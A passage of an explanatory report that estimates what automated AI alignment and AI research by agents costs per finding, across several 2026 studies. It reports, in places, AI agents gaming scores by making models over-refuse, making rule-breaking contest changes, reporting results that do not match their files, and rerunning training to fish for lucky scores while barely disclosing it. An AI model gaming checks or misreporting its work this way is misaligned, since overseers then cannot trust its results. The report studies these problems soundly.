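Five agents working for the full 48 hours would use 240 agent-hours, or $960 of inference. Some runs may have cost less, since a team could stop early if its scores stopped rising.

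The study gives no price for processor time. If each method takes half an hour of training and half an hour of scoring on an H200, 150 methods need 150 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that adds $600 and brings the run to $1,560, or about $10 per method. The run would cost $1,260 at $2 an hour and $2,460 at $10 an hour.

A human idea cost up to $1,200, so a full run of agents cost about as much as one or two human ideas. At the assumed $4 processor price, all ten runs, with 1,601 methods, would cost at most about $16,000, or $1,600 per failure. The 30 human ideas would have cost up to $36,000 for seven failures, or about $5,100 per failure.

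These figures allow a rough estimate of the human-relative cost at a fixed score, which the weak-to-strong experiment could not provide. On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents needed 43 agent-hours to match the best human idea. This cost about $280, made up of $172 for inference and about $108 for processors at three methods an hour. There were five human ideas per failure on average, at a total cost of up to $6,000. The human cost includes all five because nobody knew in advance which would be best. The human work would therefore have cost up to about 21 times as much as the agents' work.

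That ratio leaves out the preparation. Each failure needed three to five benchmarks for the agents to work on and one held-out benchmark, so the study needed 40 to 60 in all. For every candidate benchmark, the researchers read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test elicited the intended behaviour. For each failure, they also had to find a target model with room to improve on all of that failure's benchmarks.

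The paper doesn't report how long the work on the benchmarks took. Suppose it took two hours per benchmark at $150 an hour. Fifty benchmarks would then cost $15,000, nearly as much as all ten runs, or $1,500 per failure. Both the human ideas and the agents' methods needed the benchmarks, so adding this cost to each brings the totals to $7,500 for the human ideas and $1,780 for the agents' methods. The human ideas then cost about four times as much, instead of 21 times. Counting rejected benchmarks and the time spent building the agents' working environment would lower the ratio further.

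Both totals also leave out smaller costs. The agents' total excludes the models that surveyed the literature, reviewed the code and graded some of the answers. It also excludes a later search for cheating, which flagged 2.4% of the methods. The human total excludes the second expert's review and the work of turning each written idea into code. A researcher who used less than the full eight hours would have cost less than $1,200.

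### The capability check and its margin of error

A method could lower deception by damaging the model, so every method also had to pass a capability check. The evaluator tested general knowledge with 300 questions from MMLU, mathematics with 200 problems from GSM8K, and instruction-following with 200 prompts from IFEval. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests was entirely below the untrained model's.

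With so few questions, the intervals are wide, so a method fails only if a score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and GSM8K scores did so for seven. IFEval scores fell for all ten, and the drop was 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures, including deception and jailbreaks. The deception method's score fell that much even though some of its training examples were included to protect instruction-following.

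Each of these drops is within the margin of error, but noise alone would produce drops in all ten runs only about once in a thousand studies. The true chance is somewhat higher, because several runs used the same target model and shared its baseline measurement. Even so, the training probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues accept that their check can rule out a collapse in capability but can't show that capability is unchanged. The conclusion of the paper's first version described the methods as "preserving general capabilities", which the later version changed to "largely preserving".

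A better check would use four times as many prompts, which would halve the margin of error. Only the winning method would need this longer test, which should take minutes of processor time. If the winner failed, the team would have to find another method, which would take more compute than the test. For a developer who needs a model that is both honest and good at following instructions, ten may be too high a count of findings.

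### Working with a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by giving one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not worked on, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

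The method failed on two unseen benchmarks but closed 69.4% of the gap on a third, InjecAgent, according to a chart in the first version. InjecAgent is the held-out benchmark for this failure, and in it the model uses tools. A team that tested the method only there would have declared it a success. The authors' conclusion that the method had learned something specific to one benchmark is therefore a little too strong.

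In a larger test on jailbreaks, each of three teams of eight agents worked on a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods, and the researchers trained and scored 453 of them. Every team improved on its own benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap. But when the researchers tried each team's best method on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

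At the $10 per method estimated above, those 453 methods would have cost about $4,500, and no winner improved on its unseen benchmarks on average. The main jailbreak run scored about 150 methods on three benchmarks each, and its winner improved on a held-out one. The comparison is imperfect because each single-benchmark winner also improved on one of its three unseen benchmarks. Still, adding a few benchmarks probably helped the success rate more than running three times as many attempts did. If checking takes two hours, as assumed earlier, an extra benchmark costs $300, the same as about 30 attempts.

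With only a single benchmark, the agents could also easily cheat by training the model to refuse more, which defeats the purpose of the task. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a separate test for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without the test for excessive refusal, an almost useless model would have looked like the safest one.

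### Audits and diminishing returns

The benchmarks all use fixed questions, so Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and talks to the target model for several turns, and a judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The agents had not optimized for these audits. On almost every failure and conversation length, the model trained with the selected method did better than the untrained model. This also held for models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

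For two failures, the researchers audited four methods from different points in the ranking by benchmark score, with 100 conversations for each. These audits are the study's best evidence that the methods change behaviour beyond the benchmarks, but they also suggest that the last part of each search added little.

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
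| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. On deception, it scored slightly better than the winner, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive benchmark score but made the model significantly worse than no training, so a team that counted every positive score as a finding would have included it.

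Four methods on each of two failures are too few to determine why the gains flatten. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks beyond a certain point, or the small models may already be near the safest behaviour they can reach after half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues also point out that the returns could be logarithmic, in which case gains would continue but each would take more effort than the last.

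Across the ten runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the search. On the $1,560 estimate, that quarter cost about $390, and the remaining $1,170 went towards the last fifth of the score. If the audits reflect real behaviour better than the benchmarks do, much of that $1,170 may have been wasted. The money is better spent on training away a second failure, or on auditing several of the leading methods instead of one.

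### Larger models and larger bills

A wasted day uses little compute when each attempt takes an hour on one processor, but the same search on a large model uses much more. In two further runs, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, first in GLM-4-32B (32 billion parameters) and then in Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion). Each agent had eight H100 processors, and the score came from Petri audits.

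At $4 an hour, inference for one of these runs would cost about $8,100. The agents' processors were available for a total of 16,128 hours, which would cost about $48,400 at an assumed $3 an hour. Inference is therefore about a seventh of the estimated bill, whereas it made up most of the bill for a small model. Including the separate processors that did the scoring would make that share even smaller.

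The run on the smaller model closed 21.6% of the safety gap, and the run on the larger model closed 38.7%. The agents submitted the best method for the larger model 80 hours before the run ended, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Under the same assumptions, those 80 hours cost nearly $27,000.

Excessive refusal was again the main obstacle. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the gap, more than twice as much as the winner, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Without this check, the reported improvement could have been twice as large at the same cost. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed because of excessive refusal.

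### The trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The production trial in April had found no significant improvement in Claude Sonnet 4. In August, Chen and colleagues instead gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a saved copy from partway through training. The checkpoint had been trained on some alignment-related examples but had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, so the trial was a small version of a weaker model aligning its successor.

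Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, as measured by Petri, without making any of them significantly worse or causing the model to refuse more harmless requests. It tried over 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples, from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

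This result is much better than the one in April, and it is the closest either experiment has come to a finding that a developer could use on a commercial model. But the comparison with the released model is uneven. Sonnet 5 searched directly for a high score on these audits and kept the best of more than 50 attempts, whereas Anthropic's production training has to serve many other purposes. The experiment covered only the ten failures and did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo it.

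Anthropic describes the winning solution as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production alignment procedure. The figure appears to compare numbers of training examples, which would put the production procedure at about 36 million, against 2,400 for the winning solution. It does not compare costs, and neither Anthropic nor the technical report gives a price for the search that produced the 2,400 examples, which trained and audited a frontier model dozens of times. At $4 an hour, 60 hours of one agent's inference would cost $240, probably a tiny fraction of the search's total cost.

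## How the comparison with human experts depends on the budget

In the August experiment, human ideas cost up to about 21 times as much as the agents' work that matched them, not counting preparation. That ratio applies at only one score, though, and a funder with $100,000 would want to know whether agents are still cheaper after the first few hundred dollars. Hourly rates aren't enough to tell, because an agent's hundredth hour on a problem may produce much less than its first, while a person's may not.

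### Two curves that cross

Imagine a graph of the score on a research task against the money spent on it. The human curve is close to a straight line, since each further $1,000 of a researcher's time buys about the same improvement. The agents' curve climbs steeply for the first few dollars and then flattens. Where the two curves cross, agents and people achieve the same score for the same money. The spending at that point is the expenditure horizon, which METR defines in a July 2026 note as, in effect, the largest budget *x* for which

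agents' score after spending *x* ≥ human score after spending *x*

METR explains the flattening by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, and more money doesn't extend that reach. Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, because the second run finds the same apples. This also means that agents should do worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

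Some work doesn't run into this limit. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for training language models. With a longer time limit, runs with the model Kimi K3 cost 3.4 times as much and produced about three times as many usable tasks, at roughly $12 each on either budget. The agents could always write another task, but when the goal is to raise a single score, each gain leaves fewer for the next attempt to find.

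A horizon of $3,300 means that agents and people achieve the same with that budget, so using the agent saves nothing at that point. The saving is largest at a smaller budget, where the agents' curve has flattened until another dollar buys no more than it would from a person. A team that can use both should switch to people there, well before the horizon.

### The price of a 1% speedup

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. From May 2024 to April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is about capabilities rather than alignment, but it is scored automatically and its contributors could say how long their improvements took.

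Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code, then raised the estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounds the cost of a 1% speedup to $2,500.

Most of those hours went to ideas that failed, so the figure includes failed human attempts, which such comparisons often omit. But the $2,500 excludes about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and discussion across 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the 24-hour average for the six records in the interviews.

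METR then ran agents based on six models, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their solutions. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

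To test the result, METR recalculated the horizons with human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%. For Opus 4.8, this gave horizons of $120 and $14,400. These horizons also show how the agent's gains grew with spending. For example, a horizon of $120 at a human cost of $1,000 per 1% means that the agent had gained 0.12% after spending $120. The table uses METR's main estimate of the human cost, $2,500 per 1%, to value each of the three gains.

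| Spending by Opus 4.8 | Speedup | Human cost of the same speedup | Human cost ÷ agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.12% | $300 | 2.5 |
| $3,300 | 1.32% | $3,300 | 1.0 |
| $14,400 | 1.44% | $3,600 | 0.25 |

The same agent on the same problem costs less than half as much as a person at one budget and four times as much at another. The comparisons at the lowest and highest budgets are less reliable than the one in the middle. One rests on a speedup of 0.12%, which is only a tenth of a second. The other uses a budget of $14,400, which is more than a run could spend, so it presumably assumes that the agent would have found almost nothing more.

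The horizon also varies 120-fold across a tenfold range of assumed human costs. METR argues that models still rank in roughly the same order, though GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at the lowest assumed cost.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs in most runs. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on processors across all their records, and one said the bottleneck "was ideas, not compute." METR thinks its set-up wasted processor time. Fixing that would make the agents cheaper but would barely change the horizon, because even if Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.5% for free, people could have matched it for $3,750.

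The contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One of the rejected changes kept training past the planned end and stopped at the first check that met the target. If only the acceptable changes count as findings, Opus 4.8 contributed about 0.9% rather than 1.5%, and people could produce that for $2,250.

Two features of the test may make the horizons too low. The March record already contained some AI-generated improvements, and the agents worked alone, although researchers normally use them as tools. A person with an agent might beat both curves, but METR has previously found that AI help can also slow people down. Memory could instead make the horizons too high. METR excluded runs that began from a much older record because agents applied improvements they remembered from later ones. It found no sign of this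 in the runs from March 2026.

The tested models were soon outdated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the newer models that the test did not include.

### Experts and agents with the same processor

Newer models did much better on *TasteVal*, an October 2026 benchmark. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built it to measure one part of research taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The model under test proposes experiments but never writes code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments and reports the results. Human experts use the same coding agent, so programming skill gives them little advantage.

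The eight tasks range from choosing training data to making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 and at most 120 hours of elapsed time. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. About three experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

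The main result is the compute multiplier, which is the processor time the best expert needed to reach a score divided by the processor time the model needed. For Claude Opus 5.5 it was 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, the model would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert all 40. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and results often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The multiplier describes experiments run one after another, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 could do the same work in the same time with fewer processors.

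### What one-thirtieth of the cost includes

An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, and an average expert run cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. The $282 covers the tokens used by all the agents and processor time at $2.50 an hour. Forty hours of processor time cost $100, which leaves about $182 for inference. The expert figure also includes salary at $119 an hour. The median expert worked 67 hours, which comes to about $8,000 in salary, so wages account for nearly all of the difference.

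Skill in choosing experiments matters more to the cost of a finding as the experiments get larger, and the multiplier of 2.3 has little to do with this. Saving 23 hours on one H100 is worth $57. If each experiment needed a thousand processors, the same saving would be worth $57,000, and the expert's salary would be small by comparison.

Neither figure includes the cost of designing and building the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours on each one, which would cost $3,570 at the experts' hourly rate. They also paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, but don't say whether the $9,123 includes that pay.

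Another problem with the expert average is that it is the price of one attempt, while Opus 5.5 beat the best of about three attempts, which together cost about $27,400 per task.

| Human cost ÷ cost of an Opus 5.5 run | One expert | Three experts, best result kept |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs only | 32 | 97 |
| With $3,570 of preparation on each side | 3.3 | 8.0 |

The bottom row applies to a team that still has to build the task. The agents' side still leaves out the post-run audits for cheating, in which a model read each run's logs and people confirmed what it flagged.

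On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost throughout. The curves never crossed, so the expenditure horizon had no finite value. The human-relative cost at a fixed score can still be used then.

This result can be reconciled with the NanoGPT result, although it looks like the opposite. The best agent on NanoGPT was Opus 4.8, whose multiplier on TasteVal was only 0.84. No other agents had worked on the TasteVal tasks, so easy improvements were still available. The experts stopped after about $9,000 each, whereas METR values the human work on NanoGPT at about $250,000. With ten times the budget, the experts might have overtaken the model, although Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear sign of that in their data.

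The result also depends on having a score. In a variant of four tasks, the model didn't know how its work would be scored and had to build its own tests. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The 0.54 is a lower bound because the experts it was compared with had worked with the score. With four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, but it is a reason for caution about applying the 2.3 to alignment questions that have no benchmark.

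### Less compute or a better result

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. But the final score, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert's gets 1, shows no significant acceleration. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months.

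Both trends come from the same runs. Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score rose by 63%, from 0.70 to 1.14.

This is probably because scores rise slowly with compute, so a small improvement in score is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Suppose that doubling the compute raises a researcher's score by 10%. A new model that scores 33% higher at every budget can then match the old model's final score with an eighth of the compute, because three doublings also raise the score by 33%.

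Which trend matters depends on what a team wants. A team satisfied with the quality experts already reach benefits from the fast trend, because reaching that quality takes less and less compute. For a team that wants a method clearly better than the experts', the relevant measure is the final score, where the best model is 14% ahead. Jaffe and Sherburn use the fast trend in their forecasts, so the choice of trend affects forecasts as well as the cost of a run.

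### Are longer tasks more expensive per hour?

In December 2025, Ord raised a different worry about the budget. METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time, had been growing exponentially, but the cost of having a model do those tasks might be growing even faster. If so, the newest agents would become less cost-competitive with people as they improved, and the trend would show performance that few could afford.

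Ord read each model's lowest cost per hour of human work off a METR chart. These rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The rates were much higher near the limit of what a model could do, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3, almost three times the human rate of $120. Models that could handle longer tasks tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but noted that the sample was small. As explained earlier, the rates are probably too high.

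The first of the argument's two claims is that an agent's cost per unit of progress rises as it nears its limit. The NanoGPT results support this, since the cost of Opus 4.8 relative to people rose tenfold between the first and last rows of the table. However, most of that money went on experiments, and Ord counted only tokens.

The other claim, that each generation of leading agents costs more per hour than the last, fits the 2026 evidence poorly. On TasteVal, agents spent $282 to get a result at least as good as one that took the median expert 67 hours. That is about $4 per hour of expert work, including the cost of the processor, on tasks more than thirty times as long as the longest in Ord's estimates. If hourly costs had kept rising with task length, the figure should have been in the hundreds of dollars. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because TasteVal gives a graded score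 on a fixed compute budget instead of a pass or fail. Its tasks also return quick, clear feedback, which suits agents, but these differences don't easily explain such a large gap.

Total spending on agents has risen very quickly, but this does not support Ord. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending has recently doubled roughly every month. An eight-hour day of human work at $150 an hour costs $1,200.

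Spending is price multiplied by quantity, and the quantity has grown. Agents at OpenAI now run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, whereas before June they ran for less total time than humans worked. These figures are not enough to determine what a result costs, or whether it costs more than it did in January.

### Last year's capability and this year's

Ord compared models that were among the best available when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that his comparison leaves out how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of fivefold per year.

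Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Better chips explain only a small part of this. Chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year according to its *Trends in AI*, so another three- to sevenfold improvement has to come from models and software. For example, developers train small models to imitate large ones, and newer models reach an answer in fewer steps.

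The estimate may be too optimistic for research. Epoch AI warns that small models trained this way do better on benchmarks than on other tasks and seem more brittle, and that below some size a model may not work as a general agent at all. Such weaknesses would show up on open research questions.

The best available performance can become more expensive each year even while any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, because new models make it worthwhile to spend more on harder problems. Ord's worry about frontier prices is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's estimate.

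In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think longer between experiments. This raised its cost by 53% and its compute efficiency by an estimated 38%, although the interval for the efficiency estimate includes no improvement. With the extra thinking, Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 5.5 but cost 42% more. A team that waited for Opus 5.5 to come out could therefore get about the same performance for about 30% less.

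A research team gains more by waiting for token prices to fall when inference is a larger share of its costs. If token prices fell tenfold, a TasteVal run would cost $118 instead of $282, but the total including $3,570 of preparation would fall by only 4%. In the NanoGPT runs, where most of the money went on experiments, the same price cut would typically have saved between 9% and 27%.

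## What research costs when no benchmark gives the score

The TasteVal and NanoGPT comparisons depended on an automatic score, which many alignment questions lack. Few measured costs exist for open-ended alignment research, and most come from studies of AI research in general, where other models or human experts judge the results. The same spending can look like a few dollars per finding or a loss, depending on who judges and how strictly.

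### Five small experiments for $15

Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, along with the papers' code, and let them choose their own questions. For each paper, a research agent proposed five small experiments to test whether a direction deserved a larger study, and had to set a pass threshold for each one in advance. For example, four of the proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth set it at 8 points and failed, although AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea.

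Separate agents wrote the code and ran each experiment on one A100 processor for at most 45 minutes. Kanke then reran the code on a fresh machine and had three AI auditors judge the results. An experiment counted as sound if most of the auditors agreed that it followed its plan and that its evidence was valid. It counted as valuable if their median rating was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. It counted as new if neither of two other AI judges found close earlier work.

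Each model worked on each paper once as a single agent and once as a team with two proposers, a critic and a lead that chose the final five experiments. A set of five experiments cost an average of $15.31 for a single agent and $23.93 for a team. These figures cover the agents' inference and the cost of implementing and rerunning the experiments. Single agents produced 41 sets and teams produced 42, so all 415 experiments cost about $1,630.

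| What counts | Experiments | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Any proposed experiment | 415 | $3.90 |
| Sound | 369 | $4.40 |
| Sound, valuable and new | 194 | $8.40 |
| Also non-obvious and beyond the source paper | 73 | $22.40 |

Nearly nine in ten experiments were sound, so requiring soundness adds only 50 cents to the cost. The cost rises mainly because many sound experiments had little value or repeated earlier work. The last row counts experiments that built on the source paper or opened a new direction, and that at least two of three AI reviewers thought few or none out of ten researchers would list as a follow-up.

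A team can test a new paper's claims with obvious experiments, which Kanke points out agents can now run for a few dollars each. If the team wants ideas it would not have had itself, the $22 figure or a higher one is more appropriate. Only 19 of the experiments opened a direction that the source paper had just suggested, which works out to $86 each even if all 19 were sound.

The count of 194 also includes duplicates, because the novelty judges compared each experiment with published work, not with the other agents' proposals. On one paper about faster text generation, all eight sets from the four larger models began with the same check of a correctness argument, so a team that bought all eight would have paid for that check eight times. The cost per distinct finding is therefore higher than the table shows, by an amount that depends on how many agents work on the same paper.

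### The judges were all models

No human judged any of the 415 experiments, so the $8 and $22 figures are only as reliable as the AI judges. Two of the three auditors were also among the models that proposed and implemented the experiments, though they did not know whose work they were judging.

The judges often disagreed about novelty. Claude Opus 5.5 found close earlier work for 28 experiments and GPT-6.1 Sol for 117. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kanke cautiously counted an experiment as new only if both judges did, but a third judge with a different idea of "close" could have lowered the count further. The auditors agreed more on research value, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.69.

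To test the auditors, Kanke had another model plant one defect in each of ten completed experiments. The auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms on the originals. If they caught the same share of real defects, about 11 unsound experiments went undetected among the 369, which would barely change the cost. But the test covered only one source paper, and a defect a model plants may be easier for other models to spot than one it makes by mistake.

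The $1,630 covers the agents but not the auditors, the novelty judges or the work of building the study. It includes no human checking because none was done. If a researcher spent an hour checking each of the 194 approved experiments at $150 an hour, that would add $29,100, about 18 times the cost of the agents.

Even a correct result from one of these experiments is modest, because they used models of up to 8 billion parameters and were meant to show whether a larger study would be worthwhile. Nobody has run the larger studies, so the share of these leads, which cost $22 each, that would hold up is unknown.

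### Cheap ideas still cost money to run

The models' prices per useful experiment varied widely. The table divides each model's total cost by its number of sound, valuable and new experiments.

| Model | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $3 | $4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $6 | $9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $7 | $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $11 | $16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $13 | $4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $52 | $9 |

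Luna and Muse Spark are small models. Luna's inference cost for proposing a set of experiments was well below a dollar, about a hundredth of Fable 5.1's. A set from Luna working alone still cost $9.10, almost all of it for implementing and running the experiments. A bad idea costs about as much to run as a good one, so using a cheap model to propose experiments saves little if most of its ideas are poor. Muse Spark working alone had the lowest cost per set, $7.40, but the highest cost per useful experiment, because only one of its 35 experiments met the standard.

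Averaged over all six models, single agents produced 13 sound, valuable and new experiments per $100, and teams produced 11. A team cost $8.62 more than a single agent and produced about 0.7 more such experiments per set. Each additional experiment therefore cost roughly $12, more than the average for either single agents or teams. The 95% interval for the gain runs from slightly below zero to 1.52, so the extra money may have bought nothing. Most of the gain came from the two small models, whose teams cost about as much as their single agents.

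### Automated papers for $9 and $1,040

Other systems write whole papers, and their costs differ even more. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three ordinary coding agents a computer science topic and brief guidelines, then left them to find an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. This set-up, called ResearchArena, produced 117 papers for about $1,000, or $9 each. The company Analemma reported spending $104,000 on its Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which wrote about 100 papers at roughly $1,040 each.

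The quality scores came from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads a manuscript, without its code, and scores it from 0 to 10 on the scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Among the three agents, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, Codex's 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24. Papers by FARS averaged 5.06. On the same scale, human-written papers that ICLR accepted averaged 5.59, and those it rejected averaged 5.34.

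The AI reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected papers are only 0.25 points apart, while the scores from ICLR's human reviewers are 1.52 points apart. The AI reviewer can hardly tell good papers from bad ones, so Claude Code's score between the two groups is weak evidence of the quality of its papers. Zhang and colleagues also read each AI review to see whether it favoured acceptance. By that measure, the AI reviewer would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected.

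| What counts as a success | ResearchArena | FARS |
|---|---|---|
| A complete paper | $9 | $1,040 |
| A favourable review from the AI reviewer | $43 | $4,700 |
| A score of at least 6 from the AI reviewer | $83 | $104,000 |
| A paper good enough for a leading conference | None in 117 | Not assessed |

ResearchArena looks far cheaper in every row where both systems have a price. FARS may have spent the extra $1,000 per paper on more thorough experiments that a reviewer without the code could not recognise, but any benefit did not show up in the manuscripts. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their processor-heavy topics on a faster chip and concluded that a lack of compute was not holding their agents back.

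Scores fell when AI reviewers could inspect the code and logs. Claude Code lost 0.85 points and Codex lost 0.42, which cut Claude Code's lead over Codex from about half a point to a tenth. Zhang and colleagues' own inspection explains some of the drop. Reported results did not match the underlying files in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 77% of Kimi Code's and 5% of Codex's. After the inspection, the team concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

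The agents were from early 2026, and the newer models in Kanke's study might write better papers. But the $9 would still be a poor guide to the cost of a finding, because it is the cost of producing a document.

### Rediscovering a known method

One way to avoid unreliable judges is to give agents a problem that people have solved but the agents have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method, developed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The task had performance metrics, but the agents could pursue any idea.

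GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $9,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Sol's result counts as zero findings, not 15% of one, because the gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol could copy, so it was not new. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. The researchers had to check every result, which added human labour to two projects that had produced nothing useful.

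Better ideas alone might not have been enough to match the human paper's result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the paper and still fell short of it. Fable 5.1 began to implement the known method but gave up after several negative experiments.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used rediscovery on a larger scale, with models from 2025. Agents were given research questions from published studies, and their conclusions were compared with the published ones. The best agents scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines the accuracy of their claims with the share of the known findings they recovered. Results also varied a great deal between runs on the same question, so one run is a poor estimate of the success rate. Current models would probably do better. Money spent on tests like these buys only an estimate of how often agents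 succeed, because the findings already exist.

### Two papers rejected by the original authors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the cost of open-ended alignment research. The team gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question, from a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and others, was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles the data the model was built for.

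Each agent had six days, $3,000 for inference and a separate budget for processors. Both did all the engineering without help, except that people had to fix one software fault. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, which are both clear rejections.

Lack of money did not cause the agents' mistakes. The personas agent used just over a third of its inference budget and the other used about 40%, for a total of roughly $2,300. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped ambitious ideas on the evidence of small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. In a repeat of the second project, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full $3,000 in just over two days but still made most of the same mistakes.

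The personas project did produce one minor result. Training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. Kirgis and colleagues call the result potentially interesting. The project produced no finding if only a publishable paper counts, but if a minor result counts and this one holds up, the finding cost a little over $1,000 in inference, plus processors and human time.

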